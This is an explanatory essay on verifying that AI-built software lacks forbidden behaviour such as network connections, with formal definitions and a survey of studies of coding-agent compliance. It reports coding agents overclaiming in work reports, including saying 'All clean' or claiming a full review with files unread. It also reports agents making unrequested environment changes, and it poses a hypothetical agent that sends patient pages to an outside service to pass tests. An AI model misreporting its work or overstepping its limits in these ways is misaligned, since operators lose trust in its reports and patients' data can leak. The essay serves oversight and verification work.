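# Verifying that AI-generated systems lack specified properties such as network connections

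## How an operator checks what an AI has built

Verifying absence means establishing that a system lacks something its owner has ruled out, such as a network connection, a hidden user account or the power to delete files. Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem for decades. People with no background in security now face it too, because anyone can order a whole program from a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises software from a description in ordinary language. The operator, the person or organisation that orders the program, then has to decide whether to accept it.

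In a hypothetical case, a clinic asks a coding agent for a program that extracts the text from its scanned patient records and builds a searchable index. The program "must make no network connection", because the records are confidential and have to stay in the building. The agent delivers several thousand lines of code that rely on 40 third-party packages. One of these, which reads image files, contacts its publisher's server 30 days after installation, and every 30 days after that, to check for a newer version. Nobody at the clinic knows about this. In its final message, the agent reports that the program works and meets the network requirement.

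### Why the agent's report does not settle the matter

The agent may have written that message without intending to deceive. Perhaps it searched the code it wrote for networking commands, found none, and never opened the 40 packages. Its statement about the whole program would then be based on an inspection of only one part.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. This figure doesn't measure how often the software was faulty, because an unsupported claim may be true and sound work may be reported inaccurately.

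For the clinic, the kind of mistakes the agents made matters more than how often they made mistakes. In a separate collection, Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In the largest subtype, with 110 claims, the agent said that something was complete when a required part was missing, or that a problem was entirely gone when an instance remained. "No network connection" is a claim of this kind. In one case an agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line stating that the tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. The collection holds only mistakes that users noticed, so it may well under-represent those that are hard to notice, such as a silent connection.

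*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents read everything they are asked to read before reporting. Twelve models were given five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The percentages do not transfer directly to the clinic's order, because that was a building job and these were review jobs. They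 apply fairly closely if the clinic then asks the agent to go through all 40 packages and confirm that none of them connects to anything.

Software can catch some false reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, that compares each claim in a report with the agent's own records. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims in their test, compared with 60% for the same model when simply asked to look for them. But even a faithful report wouldn't establish whether the clinic's system makes network connections. An agent could truthfully report "I searched the source files and found no networking code" while the image package still contacts its publisher.

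### The terms of the problem

The clinic's order contains a specification, a statement of what the delivered system must and must not do. A specification can be in ordinary language, as this one is, or in logic, where each term has a fixed meaning and a tool can compute with it. The clause about the network is a requirement of absence, meaning that something must not be present or must never happen.

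The artefact is everything delivered, including the source code that programmers read and write, the compiled program that the computer runs, its configuration and, if the order includes a machine, the hardware. The 40 packages are part of the artefact, as is the code the agent wrote itself.

Testing means running the artefact on chosen inputs and observing what it does. How much a passed test shows depends heavily on who chose the inputs. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built complete AI agents from written requirements, with two sample cases to practise on. The finished agents were then graded on six cases that the builders had never seen. Those that had scored 90 or more out of 100 on the practice cases averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. An indexing program is much easier to build, so the drop would presumably be smaller, but a clinic that receives a program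 with a list of passed tests should ask whether the agent had access to those tests while it worked.

An audit is an examination of the artefact itself: its code, list of packages and settings. A person can do it by reading, and a tool can do part of it by static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. An audit can find code that no test triggered, if the auditor looks in the right place and understands what is there.

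A machine-checked proof is a proof in formal logic in which a small program has checked every step. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* that a proof covers all executions within a given mathematical model of how the program behaves, whereas a test checks only specific executions. The operator need not trust the person or AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. This makes such proofs attractive for AI-built software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecasts that they will become mainstream and writes that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

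Proofs have so far been rare because they take so much work. Tu and colleagues cite 22 person-years of effort for seL4, a small operating-system core. A lecture table from the University of Cambridge compares three methods: code review is cheap but varies in reliability, tests cost more and are reliable for the paths they exercise, and mathematical proof has a very high cost and "absolute" reliability. "Absolute" is too strong, because a proof holds only for the model and the statement proved, and either may not match the system the operator actually has.

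### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification matches what the operator wanted. Operators easily confuse the two. Suppose the clinic's program never opens a connection but saves its index in a folder that the office backup service copies to a remote data centre every night. The program meets the specification because it makes no connection of its own, but the patient data still leave the building.

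Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, express the distinction in set notation. *U* is the set of all programs that satisfy the user's intent, and *S* is the set of all programs that satisfy the formal specification. The user wants a program *p* that belongs to *U*, but a tool can establish only that *p* ∈ *S*. The researchers expect *S* to contain *U* (*S* ⊇ *U*) because people leave things out when they describe what they want. For example, an instruction to create a file at a certain path may omit the file's contents, owner and access rights. A program can therefore belong to *S* but not to *U*, as the clinic's program does when the backup service is taken into account.

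No tool can close that gap alone, because *U* exists only in the user's head. A user who does not know the programming language cannot inspect *p* either. Councilman and colleagues therefore add an intermediate formal language that stays close to ordinary wording. The user reads a short statement in this language and confirms that it matches the intent, and a verifier then compares the program with the statement. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a specialised language for configuring computers, their system verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. They doubt that the same technique would work for every language, but the division of labour is a more general idea. The operator is still responsible for validation, but can do it by reading one statement carefully instead of several thousand lines of code, while the tool checks the code against that statement.

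A specification can also be too strict. It then rejects programs the operator would have been happy to use, which wastes money but doesn't cause a leak. When the requirement is that a system lack some property, the dangerous errors are therefore omissions from the specification.

### Why absence is harder to confirm than presence

A trace is the sequence of events in one run of a program, such as opening a file, reading a page and writing an entry to the index. The program meets the requirement that it be able to index a scan if, in at least one trace, it takes in a scan and produces a correct entry, so a single successful run is enough to prove this. The requirement that the program make no network connections applies to every trace it could ever produce. One run with a connection proves that the program violates this requirement, but a run without one does not rule out a connection in any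 other run.

Staff at the clinic might try the program for two weeks on 5,000 scans while a monitoring tool records any network traffic, and find none. That result is accurate, but it provides no evidence about day thirty, when the image package first contacts its publisher. A longer trial would have caught this behaviour, but only someone who already knew about the thirty-day delay would know how long to run it. Testing every possible run is not feasible, because each new scan, date, setting and error message can produce a different trace.

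No finite set of tests can prove that a program indexes every scan correctly, just as none can prove that it never contacts a server. After delivery, however, ordinary use reveals missing features but not unwanted ones. If the index leaves out a record, a nurse will eventually search for it, fail to find it and complain. If the program contacts a server at night, the index still works the next morning, so nobody has a reason to look for the connection.

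An auditor also has to search more code to confirm that a property is absent than to confirm that one is present. The auditor can confirm that the program builds an index by finding the code that builds it and seeing it work. But confirming that nothing connects to a network means accounting for all the code, including parts whose purpose is unrelated to networks, such as the component that opens image files, where few people would look first.

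An operator can learn about more than single runs by reasoning about the code, through an audit or a proof. Alternatively, the operator can remove what the system needs to connect to a network. On a computer with no working network hardware, the update check fails whatever the packages contain.

### Why reading every line no longer keeps pace

In principle, a competent person could confirm that a system lacks a property, such as a network connection, by reading the whole system, including its packages. Careful reading by a second programmer was the standard safeguard for a long time. It remains a good one for short programs, but the volume of material makes it difficult for larger ones.

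Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. In the same filing, it said the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

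Both companies sell AI coding tools and did their own counting. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that the company concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the upward trend is hard to dispute. GitHub, the largest host of program code, counted 7.4 billion commits (recorded changes) in September 2026, six times as many as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

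With the 45-fold increase, an engineer who needed one hour in 2024 to read a colleague's output for the day would now need 45 hours at the same speed. Google says its developers still review AI-generated code, but a reviewer mostly checks whether a change does its job, rather than whether the system lacks a particular property.

A programmer hired by the clinic could read several thousand lines of code in days. But the 40 packages and their dependencies are likely to be far longer, and each update replaces part of what the programmer has read. In *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, Lavigne (2026) concluded from his own experiment that he no longer had to read all AI-generated code line by line, but must always verify it, by reading it, by machine-enforced constraints, or by both. For the clinic, a machine-enforced constraint would have to cover the lines that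 nobody reads. It would also need an exact list of the events that count as a network connection, which the order to the agent does not include.

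## What "no network connection" means

The clinic's condition, "must make no network connection", has at least six reasonable readings:

- The source code that the agent wrote contains no network code, meaning no instructions for communicating with other computers.
- The whole program contains no network code, including the 40 packages and whatever they rely on.
- The program performs no network event in any run.
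- The place where the program runs offers no route to another computer.
- No information about the records reaches an outsider by any channel.
- The machine has no physical means of communication, such as a cable port, a radio or a USB port.

A program can satisfy one reading of "no network connection" and violate another, so an agent and an operator who read the phrase differently can honestly disagree about whether a delivered program meets the requirement.

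### Where the readings part

The delivered program passes if only the source code the agent wrote counts, but it fails if the packages count too, because the image package contains the code for its update check.

Searching every package for network code still doesn't show whether the program will use the network. Suppose another package reads PDF files and includes a function for fetching a PDF from a web address, but the indexing program never calls that function. An operator who insists on "no network code" would have to reject a harmless program or pay to have it rewritten. Conversely, a program with no network code can use an ordinary command to open a file on another computer's drive, and the operating system will fetch the contents over the network.

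Whether a network route exists depends on where the program runs. The update check fails on a computer without a network but succeeds once somebody copies the program to a laptop with Wi-Fi. A program that never tries to connect behaves the same way on both machines. The agent can deliver such a program, but it doesn't control the clinic's network, so the clinic is responsible for any guarantee about routes.

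Removing the route and removing the hardware differ mainly in how easily someone can undo them. A firewall, which blocks traffic according to a list of rules, closes a route until an administrator changes a rule. A computer with no network hardware stays disconnected until someone adds a part, as long as it has no physical links beyond those shown in its design.

The broadest reading is about information, and computer scientists have long studied it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program from transmitting information to any program except its caller. The typical case is a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and does not want the data to leak. Lecture slides from Purdue University list the kinds of leak Lampson considered. One of the simplest, which requires no network, is for the program to write to a permanent file that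 the program's owner can read. The clinic's backed-up index folder is the same kind of leak, except that the backup company is the reader.

### No network event in any run

The clinic wrote that the program must *make* no connection, and a program makes connections while it runs. Interpreting the requirement as a claim about the program's runs therefore fits the wording best, and that claim is also easy to state exactly.

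Let Net be the set of network events. It might include opening a socket (the endpoint that a program requests from the operating system in order to exchange data), sending a packet and receiving one. Let NoNet be the set of all traces that contain no such event:

NoNet = { *t* : no event in *t* belongs to Net }

Write Traces(*S*) for the set of all traces that the system *S* can produce. Then *S* complies if

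Traces(*S*) ⊆ NoNet

which means that every trace *S* can produce is also a member of NoNet. This way of defining compliance follows Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set. Their executions are sequences of states where the clinic's traces are sequences of events, but this makes no difference to the argument.

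NoNet is a safety property. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) defines a safety property as a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. A safety property need not involve danger. One of Lamport's examples is that a program never stops without having produced the correct output. The clinic's order also contains a liveness property, that every scan must eventually appear in the index.

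Alpern and Schneider turned the idea of a safety property into a formal definition. Let σ be a run, let σᵢ be its first *i* steps, and let β be any continuation. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ *P*

In words, every run that violates *P* reaches a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. In the run where the image package contacts its publisher on day thirty, that point comes immediately after the contact. Whatever the package does next, even if it closes the connection, deletes its log and never connects again, the run will contain a network event. The same holds for every other run outside NoNet, so NoNet meets the definition.

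Under this definition, a violation happens at an identifiable moment, so a monitor that observes every event can detect it immediately and could stop the program there. A monitor cannot detect a violation of "every scan eventually appears in the index" this way, because a missing scan might still appear later.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar example, a policy that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. Like NoNet, this is a safety property because no later event can undo a network write. It is weaker than NoNet because it would let the image package check for updates when the program starts, before it has opened any scans. A clinic that wanted automatic updates might prefer this policy, but it would have to make sure that nothing confidential enters the program another way, such as through a search box, before it writes to the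 network.

### No information to outsiders

A requirement that directly states the clinic's purpose, keeping the records confidential, looks quite different from NoNet.

The standard version is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each of them some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, let *p*(*w*) be the command sequence *w* with every command from group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*, *u* sees the same output after *w* as after *p*(*w*). They also apply the idea to particular commands. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file do not interfere with *u*, and the file did not exist at the start, *u*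 will always be shown that there is no such file, even after another user has created it.

In the clinic's case, *G* is the staff who feed in the scans and *u* is anyone outside. The machine in this model is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same commands. Now take two runs that differ only in what the staff fed in. Each of them looks to the outsider like the run with the staff's commands deleted, so they also look like each other. This gives the form in which people usually state noninterference today:

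for all *t* and *t*′ in Traces(*S*): if public(*t*) = public(*t*′), then seen(*t*) = seen(*t*′)

Here public(*t*) stands for the inputs that are not secret, such as the date and the settings, and seen(*t*) for everything an outsider can observe. If the program indexes Mr Smith's record in one run and Mrs Jones's in the other, an outsider must not be able to tell which run took place.

The formula refers to two traces, and no rule about single traces can replace it. Suppose program A always sends the digit 0 to an outside server, and program B always sends 1. Neither reveals anything about the records, so both satisfy noninterference, and a rule about single traces would have to permit every trace of both. Program C sends 1 if a certain patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Each trace of C is also a possible trace of A or B, because A sends 0 when the patient is healthy and B sends 1 when the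 patient is diabetic. The rule would therefore have to permit C as well, although C reveals the diagnosis every time it runs.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the permitted systems, and *S* satisfies the hyperproperty **H** if Traces(*S*) ∈ **H**. All the information-flow policies they examined were hyperproperties that no property of single traces could express. They do not claim this for every such policy, because researchers have not agreed on a definition of "information-flow policy". Hyperproperties also include requirements about robustness and about what someone can know. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages that researchers have since built for specifying hyperproperties.

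An inspector who watches program C for a day and sees it send a 1 cannot tell whether that is a leak. To find out, the inspector needs a second run in which only the diagnosis differs. One run is enough to show that C violates NoNet, because sending any message violates it.

Revisions can also affect the two kinds of requirement differently. If a program satisfies NoNet and the agent only removes some of its possible runs, the new version satisfies NoNet too. Under some definitions of secrecy, the same kind of change can violate the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. If a revision removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret, even though it does nothing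 that it could not have done before. The stricter formula above avoids this problem by ruling out the random version, in which two runs with the same public inputs can produce different outputs.

### Neither requirement contains the other

A program that sends "hello" to an outside server whenever it starts, before it opens any record, satisfies noninterference because the outsider receives the same word at the same point whatever the records contain. But the program breaks NoNet in every run.

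The program that saves its index in the backed-up folder does the reverse: it satisfies NoNet, but the patients' data still leak.

The image package's update check resembles the "hello" program. If it sends only its own version number, on a schedule unrelated to the scans, it breaks the clinic's rule without harming the clinic's purpose. The clinic still has good reason to refuse the check, even though an agent might argue that this makes it acceptable. Someone would have to show that the message never depends on the records, in this or any later version of the package, and a channel that delivers new versions can deliver code that behaves differently.

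Noninterference is closer to what the clinic wants, but asking for it raises two difficulties. First, it is very strict. A program that reports how many pages it has indexed, so that the supplier can send a bill, violates it. Second, the result covers only what is on the list of things an outsider can observe. If seen(*t*) includes the content of messages but not their timing, a program that sends "hello" after finishing each record passes, although an observer with a clock can work out roughly how long each record is. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge this limit. They assume that their output function covers all the information the system gives to users, and add that users can presumably learn things in other ways outside the system, which they do not attempt to describe.

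An indexing program doesn't need to communicate with anyone outside, so NoNet together with a rule about where the program may write files is probably the better choice. This combination forbids some harmless behaviour, but a single event is enough to show a breach.

### Five hard cases

How much NoNet excludes depends on which events belong to Net and how much of the computer belongs to *S*. The following cases show where the clinic has to decide.

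**A socket used only within the machine.** Many programs display their search page in a web browser by running a small web server on the same computer. The browser reaches it through an address that always means "this computer", so the data never leave the machine. This breaks the rule if Net contains every socket, but not if Net contains only traffic to other computers. Allowing such a server is risky because one wrong setting can make it answer requests from the whole office network, and another program on the computer could receive the data and pass them on. The clinic can avoid both problems by counting every socket and asking for an ordinary search window.

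The indexing program might use the network through another program, by starting a separate download tool or asking the mail program to send an error report. Its own trace then contains the event "start another program" but no network event. If *S* is only the indexing program, it complies, which is plainly not what the clinic meant. *S* therefore has to include every program the indexing program starts, and Net has to include requests that make an already running program use the network.

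Before a computer can contact a named server, it does a **name lookup**, which queries a name server for the numerical address. The indexing program can leave this to the operating system, and the query usually travels as a single packet, without any connection in the technical sense. A programmer could truthfully say that the program made no connection. But the name itself can carry data. If it begins with a patient's surname and diagnosis and ends with a domain that an attacker owns, the lookup can send the surname and diagnosis to the attacker's name server, so lookups belong in Net.

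**A download at installation.** The installer may fetch the 40 packages from a public server, after which the program never uses the network. If traces begin when a staff member first opens the program, NoNet holds. No records have leaked either, provided the installer had no access to any. But the clinic can't be certain what it has installed, because the server may supply different files next month. The clinic can ask the agent to deliver all the files together and require an installation that works offline.

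Suppose a nurse copies the index to a USB stick and takes it home. The program has not used the network, so no requirement on its network use could have prevented this. If the program itself writes to any drive that someone plugs in, a rule about where it may write files will catch that. The clinic can address the nurse's copying through its own rules or by using a machine without usable USB ports. Disabling the ports also removes one route to the internet, since a phone plugged in to charge can give the computer a connection.

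### The clinic's sentence as a checkable requirement

Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages in securing a system: finding out what its users need, expressing the need as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. Only the last is purely mathematical. The clinic's original sentence belongs to the first stage. With the decisions above, it can become:

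1. In every run, on any date and with any input or settings, the indexing program performs no network event. "The indexing program" includes its packages and every program that it starts.
2. A network event is any of the following, whether or not it succeeds: opening a socket, including one that stays within the machine; sending or receiving data over a network; looking up a network name; opening a file on another computer; or asking another program to do any of these.
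3. The program writes files only to the index folder on the computer's internal disk.
4. The agent delivers every file needed for installation, and the installation performs no network event.
5. The clinic runs the program on a computer with no route to any other computer, and lets no person or program copy the index folder to anything that leaves the building.

The first four clauses apply to what the agent delivers, and the fifth applies to the clinic. The PDF package with the unused download function may stay, because the requirement concerns what the program does, not which code it contains.

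If OnlyIndex is the set of traces in which the program writes only to the index folder, the first three clauses together require that

Traces(*S*) ⊆ NoNet ∩ OnlyIndex

where ∩ means that a trace must belong to both sets. Alpern and Schneider note that the intersection of two safety properties is again a safety property, so a breach of either part still happens at an identifiable moment.

Some tools for checking AI-written code already accept requirements close to this form. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposes a system in which the user picks safety properties from a prepared list and the AI has to supply a proof that its code respects them. The system relies on an effectful interface, a fixed list of procedures that the program must use to affect anything outside itself. The prototype's list covers only file operations, such as opening, reading, writing and copying.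 A user might therefore be able to express something like the third clause with it, but the first clause would need an interface that also includes sockets, name lookups and the starting of other programs.

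## How often AI-built software departs from its instructions

Four of the clinic's five clauses are instructions to the coding agent, and the fifth applies to the clinic itself. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents follow instructions like these, but none of the studies below was designed to test a ban on network connections in finished software. They cover many other kinds of rule, such as which files an agent may change, which libraries it may use and how it should name things. The clinic can use their figures to judge roughly how much to trust an agent with a written rule, but not to calculate how often an agent would break the clinic's own instructions.

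### Standing rules in real projects

Many programmers keep a file of standing instructions in each project, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of every session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex obeyed these files in everyday work. From 268 public projects, they gathered 621 versions of the files and 6,541 commits that the agents had made while those versions were in force.

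Checking every commit against every rule by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had AI models turn the rules into small checking programs, or scripts. One model picked out each instruction and described what compliance would look like in the files. If a rule said that method names must follow a certain capitalization pattern, for example, the description said that every method name added or changed in the commit must fit that pattern. A second model then wrote ten candidate scripts for each rule, along with ten test pairs, each containing one invented commit that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script succeeded on 60% or more of the same pairs.

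Many rules dropped out along the way:

| Condition | Rules left |
|---|---|
| The first model picked it out as a possible instruction | 14,902 |
| The file states it directly | 10,324 |
| It asks for something concrete | 8,726 |
| The changed files would show whether the agent complied | 6,552 |
| The second model produced an acceptable script | 4,123 |
| At least one commit touched a relevant type of file | 2,053 |

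The researchers could measure about 14% of the original statements. Rules about how to work were especially hard to measure. An instruction to run a style checker is clear, but nobody can tell from the finished code whether the agent ran it.

On average, agents complied with a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every commit checked and 37.3% in none, leaving 8.3% in between. Small samples explain part of this split. Half the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But even among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% scored 0% or 100%.

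When broken rules are spread this unevenly, the clinic can't check a few of its clauses and estimate from them how well the agent kept the rest. Finding that the program writes only to the index folder is little evidence of whether it also stays off the network.

The 59.8% figure is rough, with errors in both directions. When one of the researchers examined 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the rule required. The most common fault was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as the rule, which made the script too strict. Other scripts were too lenient. When given a commit unrelated to the rule, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance. The researchers tried to screen out such commits by file type, but some probably got through. The scripts also examined whole files, not just the agent's changes, so a violation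 that existed before the agent started could be attributed to it.

Voria and colleagues do not report prohibitions separately. They do report security rules, but only 18 reached the last stage, which is too few to support any conclusion about security rules in general. Average compliance with those 18 was 58.6%.

### Obedience and habit

An agent may comply with a rule because it would have done the same thing without it. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what agents do when they aren't given the rule. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, three times each. Each job came with 25 to 35 rules, spread across the places where an agent finds instructions, including the project file, the tool descriptions and the user's messages. For some rules, the researchers also ran tasks on nine models with the rule left out, and recorded a behaviour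 as the default if at least five of the nine showed it. For the other rules, they relied on earlier labels, some of unknown origin.

Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. All 12 models did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that went against the default.

An agent building an indexing program has little reason to write networking code of its own, so in most cases it would probably comply with that part of the clinic's ban without being told. But it may well be in the habit of installing popular packages without reading them, or of building a search page that runs in a web browser. Where the ban conflicts with such habits, the clinic should expect more failures.

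### Are prohibitions easier to follow?

Huang and colleagues found that agents broke rules that forbid something or set a maximum slightly less often than rules that demand an action or set a minimum. Agents broke the first kind in 20.8% of 8,443 verdicts and the second kind in 23.8% of 27,306 verdicts.

The three-point difference may not mean much, because an AI model, GPT-5.2, was used in about 87% of the verdicts. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases that both could decide. The finding about habit is more reliable, because it held when the researchers counted only the verdicts that ordinary programs reached without an AI judge. Every model still did worse on rules that went against the default, by an average of 13 points.

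A second benchmark produced similar results for prohibitions. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, took 358 programming tasks from 23 open-source projects and added about eight rules to each, based on the kinds of demands developers make of coding agents. They tested ten models, nine of them in two different agent programs, and judged compliance from both the final code and the record of the agent's actions. Simple programs checked the rules they could, such as a limit on the number of changed files, and an AI judge checked the rest. On a sample of 480 checks, the AI judge agreed with the majority view of five engineers 89.4% of the time.

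The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the individual rules. Across 14 of the other combinations of model and agent program, compliance was highest for rules about dependencies (72.4%) and about security and dangerous operations (68.7%), and lowest for rules about reporting (41.0%). Zhu and colleagues note that the rules in the highest-scoring groups are often local prohibitions, which a cautious agent can satisfy by leaving things alone. They also warn that the top two groups contain only 49 rules each, too few to establish that agents follow those rules better.

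An agent could obey a rule such as "do not edit this folder" by leaving the folder alone. That would not be enough for the clinic's ban on network connections, because the program needs packages to read images and extract text, and any of them might connect to a server. One of the simple checks in this benchmark looks for imports of a forbidden module. If the check covered only the agent's own code, the clinic's program would pass even if one of its packages connected to a server.

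The engineers' comparison also revealed a problem with using a second AI to check the first one's work. In some cases, the agent acknowledged a rule in its final report but had not acted on it. The human engineers consistently marked these cases as failures, while the AI judge was more lenient. Such cases made up 19.4% of their disagreements.

### Many rules and long jobs

An agent that usually follows each rule can still break at least one of them most of the time. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models build 100 software projects, with a scripted user adding and changing requests over about seven turns per project. An average of 13 rules were in force per turn. Scripts checked the rules that had clear-cut answers, and a separate AI agent inspected the project to check the rest. Both methods agreed with human assessors on about 92% of a sample of 400 checks.

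The models followed between 60.6% and 80.4% of the rules, but they followed every rule in only 1.1% to 12.7% of turns. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the drop. If an agent keeps each of 13 rules with probability 0.804, and the failures are independent, it keeps all of them with probability

0.804¹³ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. GLM-5.2, the model that followed 80.4% of the rules, managed 12.7%, so its failures seem to have clustered in the same turns to some extent. The clinic has four clauses for the agent. At 80% each, and again assuming independence, all four would hold in about 41% of deliveries. The true figure for the clinic could be quite different, but it shows how quickly the odds fall even with a short list.

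Compliance also declined as the projects went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 81.6% of the rules in the first two turns and 58.2% in turns nine and ten. GLM-5.2 declined less, from 85.8% to 76.1%. Compliance fell less for rules in the project's instruction file than for rules in the user's messages, and agents followed changes to existing rules less reliably than new rules. This suggests that the clinic should put its clauses in the instruction file before work begins. If it starts with "no network connection" and tightens the wording halfway through, the agent may keep following the old version.

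Where the clinic puts the ban could also matter if another instruction contradicts it. In a small separate experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues gave agents pairs of conflicting rules in different places. The agents tended to follow rules in the system prompt, the project file or the user's message over those in a tool's description. The conflicts concerned style, so the result may not hold for a ban on network use.

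An AI agent may break many rules while building a program that works well. Claude Opus 4.6 produced software that ran in 98 of the 100 projects and provided 90.2% of the requested functions, but it followed every rule in only 8.7% of its turns. If staff at the clinic try the search window and find that it works, they learn almost nothing about whether the agent followed the other clauses.

### Changes that nobody asked for

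Sometimes an agent does what the operator asked and then does more. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with about 7,400 small tasks, in which agents had to complete a function, delete a file, move code from one file to another, or run or test an existing function. A program compared the files before and after to find unrequested edits. An AI judge read the agent's logs to decide whether the agent had changed the computer's software environment more than the task required, for instance by installing packages. The judge's decisions matched those of human annotators in 92.5% of the sampled cases.

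In tasks that only involved running or testing a function, the agent program OpenHands with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the environment in 53% of cases. With the same model, the agent programs smolagents and Agno did so in 11% and 5% of cases. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28%. The large differences between programs using the same model suggest that an agent's tools strongly affect how often it makes such changes. Do and colleagues traced some of the unwanted file changes in OpenHands to a tool that combines reading and writing, which lets the agent alter files even when its task only requires reading them.

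These figures count changes a task did not need, which is not quite the same as breaking an explicit ban. The researchers also did not record whether the installed packages connected to anything. The clinic's ban still covers every package an agent installs.

### Four ways the clinic's ban could fail

An agent might overlook the ban and break it. Suppose the clinic mentions the ban in its first message and then spends eight turns on the layout of the search window. In the tenth turn it asks for clearer error messages, and the agent adds a component that sends crash reports to a web service. The decline that Wen and colleagues measured over successive turns would fit this failure. Repeating the ban, or keeping it in the instruction file, may help.

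The agent might remember the ban but misunderstand it. It could take "no network connection" to mean that no records may leave the building, and write a program that downloads a dictionary for text recognition the first time it starts. That program sends out no patient data, but it does use the network. AI models do make this sort of mistake, as with the scripts that treated an example as the rule in the study of instruction files. The clinic's second clause lists the exact network events it covers, which is meant to prevent such a misreading.

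In a third case, the agent understands the ban and breaks it to get working code. The text-recognition package can't read faded handwriting, so the tests keep failing until the agent sends the difficult pages, which contain patient records, to a third party's online recognition service. Zhu and colleagues labelled most failures in their benchmark as cases where the agent had either missed a rule or given it low priority. They treat these labels as hypotheses, since a record of an agent's actions doesn't show why it acted.

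If following rules often got in the way of working code, adding rules should lower the number of tasks that agents complete. In the main comparison by Zhu and colleagues, completion rose by 0.7 percentage points on average, with gains for some combinations and losses for others. The rules might rarely have got in the way, or agents might have ignored the inconvenient ones. The researchers note that an agent can solve a task while ignoring a rule. A clinic could make this less likely by telling the agent what to do when a rule conflicts with the task, for example to leave the page out of the index and list it for a member of staff.

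Finally, the agent might obey the ban in everything it writes and still deliver a program that breaks the ban through a side effect. This happened with the image package's update check, because the agent chose the package without reading it. In the tests by Do and colleagues, the most common fault was failing to read the right files before acting. It occurred in up to 98.5% of the tasks that involved running or testing a function, although this figure includes cases where agents read more files than they needed.

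Reminders and precise wording do little to prevent side effects, because the agent breaks the rule without detecting it. None of the studies shows how failures divide among these four causes. For a program built on 40 packages, a side effect seems to me the most likely cause, since a package that nobody has read can break the ban even if the agent hasn't forgotten or misjudged it.

### Does asking more firmly help?

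Do and colleagues tested stricter instructions on two agent programs, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added rules based on the mistakes they had seen, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files before acting. The average rate across all 11 kinds of fault went from 12.8% to 13.0% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands. Unnecessary changes to the environment became less common in OpenHands (26.2% to 17.6%) but more common in smolagents (6.5% to 8.3%).

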